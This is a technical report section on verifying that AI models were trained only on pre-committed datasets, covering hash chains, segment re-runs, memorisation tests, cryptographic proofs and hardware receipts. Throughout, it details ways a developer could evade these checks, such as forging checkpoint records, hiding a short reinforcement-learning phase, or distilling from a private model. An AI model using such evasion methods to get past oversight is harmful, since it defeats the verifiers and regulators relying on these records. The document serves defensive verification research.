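Competitors can learn even from this filing that a run is about to start. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore users, one supporter of transparency logs said his company had "to be careful who it's transparent to at what [time]". A developer could keep the size and content of its run secret, but hiding the entry itself would also prevent monitors from counting entries.

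Other users in the study complained about the manual effort of monitoring a log and about using one from a network with no outside connection. The second problem is manageable for dataset commitments, since an employee can carry a 64-digit hash from an isolated training cluster to another computer.

### Draft Article IV

The closest existing proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Article IV would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but governments would have to report them to an international technical body before the runs start.

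The report has to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the technical body would examine the data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system. Their access would be logged, and the data would be protected against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

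This goes further than a dataset commitment, because the inspectors see the data and can stop the run. But Article IV does not mention hashing the data, and it forbids inspectors from taking data away. Months later, inspectors would have no independent way to confirm that a file was the one they had approved. Recording a hash would solve this, and an inspector could copy its 64 digits onto paper if the treaty made an exception for hashes.

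An on-policy run has no complete training data to report in advance. Article IV leaves open whether reporting the prompts and scoring code would be enough. The approved list of techniques could resolve this by excluding on-policy reinforcement learning.

Article IV also addresses small changes during a run, such as Marin's change of batch size. The technical body would approve a set of minor modifications beforehand, and the developer would report any that it made. A filing in a transparency log could list permitted changes in the same way.

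The reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is too high to exclude on-policy training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total, would take about a week to reach it. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per model parameter, and training on it takes six. A developer could therefore generate 78 million rollouts of 2,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, and train the model on all of them, without reporting anything. To support a claim that a model never went through on-policy training, a developer would have to file every run that shaped the model, however small.

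### Notice requirements in current law

No law in force appears to require a developer to commit to its training data before a run. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice, because a provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training or the provider learns that it will. For a planned run of that size, the notice could be due before training ends, and sometimes before it begins. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it need not include the training data or a hash of it.

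A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report plans to train the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Newer proposals focus on copyright. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of the copyrighted works used in training. A proposed American law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to publish a Training Data Use Record, and the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the requirement. As the paper describes them, neither proposal involves filing before a run. A list of copyrighted works would presumably also omit a developer's own rollouts, the data that matters most for excluding on-policy training.

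### Runs that nobody filed

A log does not show a run that the developer never filed. IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), an individual draft about records of data access, explains that chaining records together reveals when entries have been removed or reordered, but not when they were never created. Detecting those omissions requires another party's record of the activity. For training, the data centre operator could file its own entry whenever a large job starts, or the chips could keep the logs that Shavit proposed. A monitor would then look for jobs without a matching commitment.

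A released model's existence shows that somebody trained it, so no second account is needed. A developer that cannot point to an earlier entry for the model has broken the filing rule. Secret models are much harder to detect. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, a filing rule would be enforceable mainly for models that developers release or submit for inspection.

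## Checking that the weights came from the committed data

Even a sound, correctly dated commitment cannot show that the released model came from the declared run. The verifier therefore also needs a record of the steps from the starting weights to the released weights, and a way to test whether the committed data could have produced each one.

### A chain of checkpoints

The record can take the form of a chain of hashes. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals during the run, and the training between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment. Write W_i for the weights at checkpoint i, O_i for the optimizer state, and a_i and b_i for the first and last batch in the segment that ends there. If R is the hash of the filed commitment, the developer computes

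$$c_0=H\big(R\,\|\,H(W_0)\,\|\,H(O_0)\big),\qquad c_i=H\big(c_{i-1}\,\|\,a_i\,\|\,b_i\,\|\,H(W_i)\,\|\,H(O_i)\big)$$

and publishes each c_i in the log as soon as it has saved the checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, suggest that a developer timestamp its training record or publish it in a public ledger, and Shavit's chips would log hashes of the weights while a run is under way. The chain is an inference that combines these two ideas.

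The verifier first computes the starting weights from the seed and compares them with W₀. Jia and colleagues had no such seed and could only test whether the starting weights looked random. Choi and colleagues consider this test too loose because a forger can choose convenient weights that still pass. The verifier then checks that the batch ranges follow each other without gaps and that the last weights in the chain have the same hash as the released model. Many developers release a compressed version with fewer bits per weight, which will have a different hash. These developers should also supply the conversion program so that the verifier can repeat the conversion.

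Publishing the links during the run also shows how long each segment took. If most segments take two hours and one takes five, the developer may have spent the extra time generating rollouts. A normal duration is much weaker evidence of honesty, since the developer could have generated rollouts on other machines.

The public part of the chain is tiny, but the developer has to store the full checkpoints until the verifier has finished. With a common optimizer and four bytes per number, each checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 840 GB, so 1,000 checkpoints take about 840 TB.

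If a model starts from existing weights, Jia and colleagues require records of all earlier training, back to a random start. A verifier who has already checked a base model can reuse the result for every model fine-tuned from it.

The chain prevents the developer from changing its record later, but the developer can put any files into it. It could finish a private reinforcement learning run first, invent a series of checkpoints that ends with the resulting weights, and publish their hashes at a believable pace. The verifier therefore has to check whether training leads from each checkpoint to the next.

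### Re-running a segment

The most direct test is segment re-execution, which Jia and colleagues developed mainly for disputes in which two companies claim to have trained the same model. The verifier starts from a checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k training steps and compares the result, W′, with the developer's next checkpoint.

The two results are rarely identical, even if everyone is honest. Graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding errors build up. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. To set one, Jia and colleagues divide the largest difference found in a run by a reference distance:

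$$\varepsilon=\frac{\max_t\, d\big(W_{t+k},\,W'_{t+k}\big)}{d_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and d_ref is the distance between two complete models that differ in their starting weights and data order. An error near 0 means the re-run matched the record, and an error near 1 means the two results are as far apart as unrelated models.

They tested this on image classifiers. Repeating all 78,000 steps of one run with the same starting weights and batches gave an error of 0.96, so rounding alone had produced an almost unrelated set of weights. Restarting from the recorded checkpoint at every step reduced the error to about 0.001, and restarting from checkpoints every few hundred steps still kept it well below 1. A verifier therefore has to restart from the developer's checkpoints along the way, rather than repeat the whole run and compare the final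 weights.

Software settings that force a chip to calculate in a fixed order reduced the error for the full run to 0.57. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and with a larger network they did not reduce the error.

To exclude on-policy training, the verifier should re-run segments on an isolated machine with code that never samples from the learner, as in the test for live feedback. If the original segment used fresh rollouts, the machine has no copy of them, so the re-run should produce different weights from the original.

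The re-run can also detect rollouts only if they moved the weights by more than the tolerance. If they contributed a tenth of a segment's movement, in a direction unrelated to the rest, the re-run would miss the recorded checkpoint by about 10% of that movement, which a tolerance of 5% would expose but one of 20% would not. Developers usually train on rollouts with a much lower learning rate than in pretraining, so a few such updates among thousands of ordinary ones might be indistinguishable from noise. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test by adding rollouts to one segment of a small run and measuring the difference.

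The verifier also needs similar hardware, which may be hard to get for the largest runs. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments, and the two parties would repeat the process until a segment was short enough for the verifier to re-run on its own hardware.

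### Fabricated transcripts

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training the model. A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that forgers could do it with far less. The forger in that paper has stolen a finished model and needs a plausible training history for it. A developer who wants to hide reinforcement learning has the same task, and may be willing to put more work into it.

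One of their forgeries exploited the fixed tolerance. The forger filled the gap between random starting weights and the finished model with invented checkpoints, spaced so closely that every step was smaller than the tolerance. The forger also declared training settings under which re-running a segment would hardly change the weights. The verifier's result was therefore always within the tolerance of the next checkpoint, even when the verifier re-ran every segment. Inventing a checkpoint took no more computing than running the model once.

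The other forgery exploited the verifier's predictable choice of segments. To save time, the verifier in the original scheme re-ran only the few largest updates in each pass through the data. The forger made a few large, genuine updates in each pass and invented the rest. A verifier that re-ran five updates per pass checked only the genuine ones.

A tolerance that depends on the size of the step stops the first forgery. Choi and colleagues divide the error by the average distance that the weights moved in the record and in the re-run:

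$$e_i=\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\big)}.$$

Here Ŵ_i is the verifier's result. If an honest segment moved the weights by 10 units and the re-run ended 0.1 units away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 0.01. If the record contains a tiny invented step and the re-run does not move the weights at all, the error is 2, the formula's maximum. Fang and colleagues tested a similar rule, and it blocked every attack known at the time. However, they concluded that nobody can currently prove such a check secure, because the theory of how neural networks train is too incomplete.

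They also tried and failed to reach the stolen weights by genuine training, which no re-run could have exposed. In the tests they show, no single training example moved a fresh model closer to the stolen one, so reordering the data could not help. When they generated artificial data to pull the weights towards the stolen ones, getting closer tended to make the ordinary training loss worse. This supports Choi and colleagues' argument that a developer cannot easily find an innocent run that ends at weights it already has, although Fang and colleagues note that better attacks may appear.

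Fang and colleagues recommend data commitments because, without one, a forger can wait until the verifier has chosen which segments to check and then invent data to fit them. A commitment forces the forger to create all the data before submitting the record. They see no need to publish the data, since the developer can send it to the verifier privately. They also recommend timestamps, so that a thief cannot copy the owner's record or build a new one around weights the owner has already released.

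In that scheme, the developer can commit to the data after training, when it knows every checkpoint. Committing before the run is stricter and, together with a dataset-derived seed, prevents the developer from tailoring examples to particular checkpoints. Committing to the learning-rate schedule at the same time prevents the developer from declaring convenient settings later.

### Testing what a checkpoint has memorised

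Re-running segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier could apply to all of them. They noticed that a language model briefly remembers the text it has just read. They define memorisation of an example d by weights W as

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\mathbb E_{d'\in D_v}\big[\mathcal L(d',W)\big]-\mathcal L(d,W),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of held-out examples that the run never uses for training. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.20 and the loss on one document is 3.05, the memorisation score for that document is 0.15. The seed also decides which examples to hold out, so the developer cannot pick them.

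The main experiment was the 18,000-step GPT-2 run, which used 491,520 tokens per step, or about 8.8 billion in total. On average, each checkpoint had memorised the data from the segment just before it more strongly than data from any other segment. A segment's score then fell gradually over later checkpoints. The same pattern appeared in three Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters, and in a GPT-2 run that went through the data twice.

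A verifier can use the pattern to check the order of the data. It takes a sample from the segment that supposedly came just before a checkpoint and measures how much memorisation of each example rose during that segment. It counts how many increases exceed the median for the whole dataset. If the claimed order is false, about half should exceed it. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a billion. Because the order comes from the dataset's hash, this result also links the checkpoint to the committed dataset.

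The test works with 1% of the data. For each segment, the verifier computes four sets of losses. Two are on 1% of the segment's examples, before and after the segment. The other two are on a held-out sample and a random sample from the whole run, each of the same size. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same example, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the training compute. This figure is calculated and excludes any segments that the verifier re-runs.

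The effect weakens towards the end of training, as the learning rate falls. It was hard to see in small samples from the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, but it remained clear in the model with a billion parameters. Developers usually do reinforcement learning at the end of training, so a verifier should rely less on this test for that stage, at least for small models.

### What the tests caught

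Choi and colleagues simulated four ways to falsify a record. In the first, the developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, which may have included undisclosed data. To simulate this, they switched between two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed much more at the join than in any normal segment, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it. Either sign would show a verifier which segment it needs to re-run.

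A developer can disguise the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints between the two runs. In a simulation, the researchers chose these so that the loss on held-out text followed the curve of a genuine run. The invented checkpoints still failed the memorisation test on 1% of the data, because they hadn't been trained on the segments that supposedly came just before them. The developer could train each one briefly on the right data, but this would change the weights further, and the total change might be unusually large.

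Adding undeclared data is the most relevant attack, because fresh rollouts would be undeclared data. The researchers picked one segment of the GPT-2 run and added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of code. The memorisation test missed both additions, because the model had trained on all the declared data and memorised it normally, and a verifier cannot test for examples it does not have. However, the weights moved noticeably further in the altered segment, and a re-run using only the declared data ended measurably away from the recorded checkpoint. Re-running also detected an addition of about 3% to a segment of the smallest Pythia model's run.

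Finally, a developer can skip part of the declared data. The model memorises skipped examples no more than held-out ones, and the test uses this to estimate how many were skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out examples fall below some low memorisation score. If the developer skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of that segment's examples should fall below the same score. Dividing the segment's share by the held-out share gives an upper limit on the fraction skipped. Using 1% of the data, this limit was close to zero for GPT-2 segments with nothing skipped and distinguished them from segments with as little as 5% missing. The test did not work well on the smallest Pythia model.

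A developer could replace documents with rollouts instead of adding rollouts to them. This would keep the number of examples the same and avoid the unusually large weight change that extra rollouts would cause, but the test for skipped data might detect the missing documents.

A modest amount of data added to a few segments can escape all of these tests. It does not show up in the memorisation scores, it may not cause a visible jump in the weights, and the verifier will probably not re-run those segments. Choi and colleagues also warn that a developer might hide larger additions by secretly lowering the learning rate in the same segment.

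### The odds of missing a short phase

If a fraction f of the segments is altered, a verifier who re-runs n segments at random misses all the altered ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 60, which takes 6% of the original training compute. If 5% of the segments are altered, the verifier misses them all about 4.6% of the time. If ten are altered, it misses them all about 55% of the time, and if one is altered, it misses it about 94% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, the verifier would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000.

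Random checks will therefore probably catch a developer who mixes rollouts into the whole run, but may well miss a short reinforcement learning phase. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a phase of several hundred steps can fit inside one segment.

More frequent checkpoints improve the odds without making the verifier repeat more training. The table assumes a run of a million steps, a hidden phase of 1,000 steps and a model with 70 billion parameters. In every row, the verifier re-runs 6% of the training.

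| Steps between checkpoints | Segments in the run | Segments in the hidden phase | Segments re-run | Chance of missing the phase | Storage for checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 60 | 94% | 0.84 PB |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 600 | 55% | 8.4 PB |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.2% | 84 PB |

The verifier does better with many short segments than with a few long ones, and it can also reproduce short segments more accurately. However, storing 84 PB of closely spaced checkpoints would be a large expense even for a leading developer. A developer could save closely spaced checkpoints only for the last part of the run and keep the wider spacing elsewhere.

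### Segments to re-run every time

The verifier should always check the last segments. On-policy reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds at its tasks, so developers normally leave it until after pretraining. Training at the end also has the most influence on the released model, because no later training dilutes it. Re-running the last 3% of the segments adds 3% to the verifier's costs. If the run ends with supervised fine-tuning, which typically uses far less compute than pretraining, the verifier may be able to re-run all of it.

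The verifier should also re-run any segment that looks unusual. In the combined protocol of Choi and colleagues, a segment goes on the list if the weights moved an unusual distance, if the loss on held-out text jumped, or if too much of the declared data seems to be missing. For this report's purpose, three further warning signs seem worth adding:

- the segment took longer than the declared chips should have needed
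- training stopped and restarted, or the settings changed
- scores on mathematics or coding tests rose sharply between two checkpoints.

The last of these takes little compute to check, because the verifier only has to run the saved models on a set of problems. A sudden improvement may have an innocent cause, such as a batch of mathematics textbooks in the committed data. Re-running the segment would show whether the committed data produced the improvement.

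The verifier should run these checks in addition to the random ones. If it used half of its 60 re-runs on a fixed list, the chance of missing alterations spread over 5% of the remaining segments would rise from 4.6% to about 21%. Choi and colleagues also need random segments as a baseline, because if a developer added data to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger and none would stand out.

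The developer must not be able to predict which segments the verifier will check, or it could behave honestly only in those. The verifier can use a randomness beacon to choose the segments after the developer has published the last link of the chain.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could cover every training step, removing the need to sample. The developer's computer performs the training and produces a short proof that it followed a particular program on particular data. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the data or the weights beyond the claim itself. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people often call short proofs zero-knowledge even when they lack this property, so a developer with secret data should check whether its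 proof has it.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that cryptographic proofs of training, which Choi and colleagues dismissed in 2023 as impractically slow, are now feasible for small adapters. Its system proves that a developer trained a LoRA adapter from a public starting model on data that matches a published commitment. Proving each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with texts of 2,048 tokens. The system then combines these proofs into one of about 4 to 6 MB, which a verifier can check in less than 0.2 seconds. The proof requires simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

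At that speed, proving 10,000 steps takes 47 to 87 hours, which is tolerable for a valuable model. Proving the GPT-2 pretraining run at the same rate would take 2.3 to 4.3 years on one system, because the run processed 4.3 million times as many tokens as one such text contains. Many systems could share the work, but GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and pretraining changes all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. The figures come from the preprint that proposes the system, so they need independent confirmation.

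Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the specified program ran correctly. If that program generates rollouts from the learner, the proof will still be valid. The proof also cannot show who wrote a committed document. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that cryptography can establish where a program obtained outside data, but not whether the data is true.

### Records signed by hardware

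Chips could produce similar evidence at training speed. For each segment, a chip would sign a receipt containing the hashes of the training program, the starting checkpoint, the batches and the resulting checkpoint. The verifier would check the signatures and confirm that each receipt's starting checkpoint matches the previous receipt's resulting checkpoint. This use of receipts is an inference from more general proposals for secure hardware.

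*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could read all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could sign claims about the chip's work, and many such processors could combine their records into one statement about a whole run. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key. The proposal includes checking which training techniques a developer used, so such a device might be able to certify directly that a run generated no rollouts.

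In April 2025 this was a proposal without measured costs, and its designers expected that early versions might have to compromise on security. Graphics chips already offered confidential computing, which encrypts work in progress and can confirm what software is running. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, but Petrie and colleagues reported that confidential computing did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In August 2026 Allen and colleagues still described the combination of AI with cryptographic tools, among which they include trusted hardware, as in its very early stages.

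| Method | Share of the run it covers | Reported or calculated cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests | Every segment, using 1% of the data | 1.3% of training | Cannot detect added data |
| Re-running 60 of 1,000 segments | 6% | 6% of training | Likely to miss a short phase |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Every step | 17 to 31 seconds per step for a small adapter | Too slow for pretraining |
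| Hardware receipts | Every step on equipped chips | None measured | The verifier must trust the chips |

For a large model today, a verifier would have to rely on the first two methods. A developer could add a cryptographic proof if its final fine-tuning stage used only a small adapter.

### Training that the developer never declared

All of these methods examine a run that the developer has declared. If the developer continues training after the last checkpoint in the chain, there is no segment to re-run, and only the hash of the model in use can expose the change. This hash is easy to check if the developer releases the weights. If customers can reach the model only over the internet, somebody has to hash the weights more than once on the machines that serve it.

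The hash must also cover everything those machines load. Otherwise, a developer could serve the weights at the end of the chain with a small adapter trained on-policy, and the main file's hash would still match.

This check can't detect a model that is kept entirely secret, because the verifier has no weights to compare. Choi and colleagues liken their protocol to inspections under the New START treaty, which checked declared nuclear launchers, and contrast it with the monitoring of uranium enrichment, which is meant to reveal undeclared weapons programmes. A secret model could also have written some of the committed data, and every segment of the declared run would still reproduce.

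## What one fixed dataset can carry over from earlier models

A model can pass every check described so far even if it learned its behaviour from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. A commitment shows when the developer fixed the data, but not where the data came from. Even a single round of training on a fixed dataset can pass on much of what an earlier model learned.

### What the file may contain

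Suppose a developer trains agent A with on-policy reinforcement learning, records 100,000 of its successful rollouts and commits to them as training data for model B. B starts from random weights that depend on the dataset's hash. Every action B will imitate comes from a policy shaped by reinforcement learning, even though the commitment is sound and B generated none of the data.

The file can also contain a reward for each rollout, since a commitment permits offline reinforcement learning. The developer can use rewards without recording them, too. Before hashing the file, it can keep only the rollouts that passed a test, which in effect gives each rollout a weight of 1 or 0.

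The rollouts may also come from a sibling run, which uses the same training program with a different seed. If the seed is derived from the dataset, the developer cannot replay that run but can still train a new model on its rollouts and rewards.

Web text is harder to control, because earlier models wrote some of it and the developer may not know which parts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, to make sure that the model had not already learned from a reasoning model's output. OpenAI released o1, the first model to work through problems at length before answering, a month later. A developer who collects web text today can't be sure that it contains no text written by reasoning models.

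### Two agents, one stream of experience

Inherited data would be a poor substitute for fresh rollouts if a learner needed to produce its own data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it does, using agents that play Atari video games. Their idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein that coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things. Only one animal chose where to go, and only that one developed adequate vision.

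In the machine version, called tandem learning, two otherwise identical networks start from different random weights. One network, the active agent, plays the game, and both train on the same batches of its experience in the same order. The other, the passive agent, plays only when the researchers measure its score. It is much like a learner whose developer has committed to a sibling run.

Both agents use a form of Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward from each action. The greedy policy always picks the action with the highest estimate. While collecting data, the active agent sometimes picks a random action instead, to explore. A replay buffer stores the active agent's last million steps, and the training program draws each batch from it.

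The passive agent usually failed to learn well from the same data that had trained the active agent successfully. Across 57 Atari games, the two agents' greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of states on average after 100 million steps. Their networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent normally chose, but less similar values to other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the values of some actions, and these errors grew during training.

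An active agent tends to correct such errors by acting on them. If it overestimates an action, it tries that action, gets less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. The passive agent can't do this, so it still picks the overestimated action when it plays. A few such mistakes can lead it into situations that the data hardly covers.

Q-learning could also make the errors worse, because it computes its training targets partly from the network's own estimates. To test this, the researchers trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. It no longer overestimated the values of actions relative to the active agent, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. They concluded that the main problem was a flexible network's poor estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data.

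They then varied the set-up, mostly on four games:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| The active agent explores more | It comes substantially closer to the active agent's score |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | Little difference |
| The passive agent's replay buffer holds more than a million steps | It falls behind more slowly, but still ends up well behind |
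| The passive agent makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| 10% to 20% of its training data comes from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| 50% of its training data comes from its own play | The gap disappears |
| It learns to copy all the active agent's action values | The gap shrinks greatly, and closes in some games |

The results for self-generated data matter most for a commitment because it excludes the learner's own rollouts. They also suggest that a developer whose model performed badly after training on the committed dataset might cheat by mixing in fresh rollouts, since even 10% might recover much of the lost performance. That would alter most segments of the run, so a verifier who re-runs random segments should detect it if the tolerance for differences is tight enough.

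Ostrovski and colleagues also tried a forked variant. They trained one agent normally, then copied its weights to a second agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy started as a strong player and the data came from its own starting policy, its scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

In another version, the researchers froze the replay buffer, so the copy trained on a fixed dataset of a million steps. These steps came from several recent stages of the agent's training instead of a single policy. The copy's performance declined more slowly but still collapsed. The researchers also replaced Q-learning with supervised learning, training the copy only to predict the total rewards in the data. Its predictions became accurate, but it played just as badly.

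The forked experiment resembles fine-tuning a known model on committed rollouts generated from its starting weights. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". If that held for every kind of model and data, committing to a dataset would severely limit what a developer could achieve with offline reinforcement learning.

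### When recorded games were enough

An earlier experiment with the same family of agents gave a much more favourable result. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents on each of 60 Atari games using DQN, a standard Q-learning algorithm. They saved each agent's entire training experience, about 50 million steps, and trained new agents on these recordings. The new agents played the games only for evaluation.

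Many of the new agents outplayed the ones that made the recordings. The most successful algorithm, REM, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates, beat the fully trained DQN agent on 49 of the 60 games. QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible rewards instead of only the average, beat it on 45. The original DQN algorithm beat it on only 17 when trained from a recording, but changing the optimizer raised this to 41. All of these new agents made five times as many updates as the agents that made the recordings.

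On five of the games, the researchers also trained agents on random parts of the recordings. With 10% of the data, REM and QR-DQN still performed about as well as the original agent on most of these games, but with 1% they did much worse. The quality of the recorded play mattered less. New agents trained on only the first tenth of a recording, when the original agent still played poorly, outperformed its best policy up to that point on most games.

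Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains the difference from their own results. Their passive agent could learn only from the last million steps, whereas a full recording runs from clumsy early play to skilled late play. The new agent therefore sees the results of many actions that it might otherwise overestimate. Agarwal and colleagues also credit the size and diversity of their data, as well as the choice of algorithm.

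Neither factor fully explains the difference. Enlarging the replay buffer in the tandem experiment helped the passive agent but did not close the gap. As a passive learner, QR-DQN did significantly better than the standard algorithm in some games and worse in others.

This comparison suggests that the dataset-derived seed, though a safeguard against on-policy training, may make offline learning from the same rollouts easier. If a developer commits to the complete record of a private run, the seed shuffles early and late rollouts together. This prevents an exact replay, but it also lets the learner draw on the whole history at once, as Agarwal's agents did. The drawback is inferred from Atari games, and nobody appears to have tested it on language models.

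The offline agents also had help that a strict commitment would forbid. Their play got worse if training went on too long, so the researchers had them play during training and used the scores to decide when to stop. A developer who had committed to a stopping rule could still save 200 checkpoints, test them after the run and release the best.

### Imitating reasoning models

Language models are first trained on a huge body of human text, and they usually learn skills from other models by imitation instead of Q-learning. In this kind of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce complete answers written by a teacher model.

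*DeepSeek-R1* directly compares imitation with reinforcement learning. R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning. The company fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without any samples from R1.

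| Test | R1, the teacher | 32B student, imitation only | Same base model, reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The student reached between 87% and 97% of its teacher's score on these four tests, and on each it beat the model that had been trained on its own attempts. A developer could have committed to the 800,000 samples before the student's run. The run would have included no fresh rollouts, even though the student's reasoning ability came from R1's reinforcement learning.

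Imitation did not carry over all of R1's performance. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a score of 79.7% on AIME 2024 for Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, whose developers added reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 32B student. That is about seven points higher than the student's score and almost the same as R1's.

Students can also outperform their teachers. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) reports a 32B student that beat all its teachers on AIME 2024 and 2025. The teachers had built each solution together, step by step, and the student had learned from R1 before this training.

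A teacher's own score also doesn't reliably predict how much a student will learn. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 despite scoring lower on the relevant tests. They trained a 7B student on 1.2 million of QwQ-32B's answers, and it scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15.3 points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size. So a verifier who knows which model wrote the data still can't put a firm upper limit on what the student can do.

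### Learning from recorded agents

Evidence from coding is more relevant to the worry about agency than evidence from mathematics, because a student can solve mathematics problems without being an agent. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and changes a program over many steps. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software problems.

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples of tasks with recorded rollouts, which raised the share of problems it solved from 29.1% to 54.0%. Two other models built from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning solved 39.4% and 42.2%. The result shows that a model can become a much more capable agent without any reward for its own actions. It doesn't show that imitation is generally better than reinforcement learning, because the other two models were trained on only about 4,500 examples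 each.

Student models trained for coding usually perform worse than their teachers. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) used imitation alone to train a 32B agent that solved up to 54.2% of the same benchmark. They consider a student's performance largely bounded by its teacher's, and the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) also describes distillation as bounded by the teacher. But when Shen and colleagues specialised a student in one program, Django, it matched its teacher on that program after 8,000 examples, while a student trained on twice as many general examples did not.

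Shen and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning may be necessary at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. A leading developer could evade the purpose of a commitment by training a private model with reinforcement learning, committing to a dataset of that model's rollouts, and releasing a student trained on them. The student's run would pass every check, though the student might lack some of the private model's abilities.

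As in mathematics, the model that performs best is not necessarily the best teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared students that were each trained on 8,100 successful rollouts from one teacher, all on a common set of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest of the teachers at solving the tasks but produced the strongest students.

Training on successful rollouts usually works better than training on an unfiltered record. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a student solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified when trained only on successful rollouts, but 28.5% when the training data also included failed attempts. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that simply copying the recorded actions worked poorly when their data mixed good and bad play.

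*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a fixed-data substitute for on-policy training. In the paper's online method, a student model attempts coding tasks, a stronger teacher model scores each token the student writes, and the student trains on those scores. This method needs fresh rollouts throughout the run.

In the offline version, the researchers collected rollouts from the student once, before training, and stored the teacher's scores with them. The developer could have hashed this file before the run. The table compares the two versions with the same loss function and matched training budgets. SWE-bench Pro and Multilingual are other benchmarks of the same kind.

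| Student and benchmark | Before training | Fresh rollouts | Fixed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Verified | 57.9% | 61.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Pro | 35.9% | 38.7% | 36.5% |
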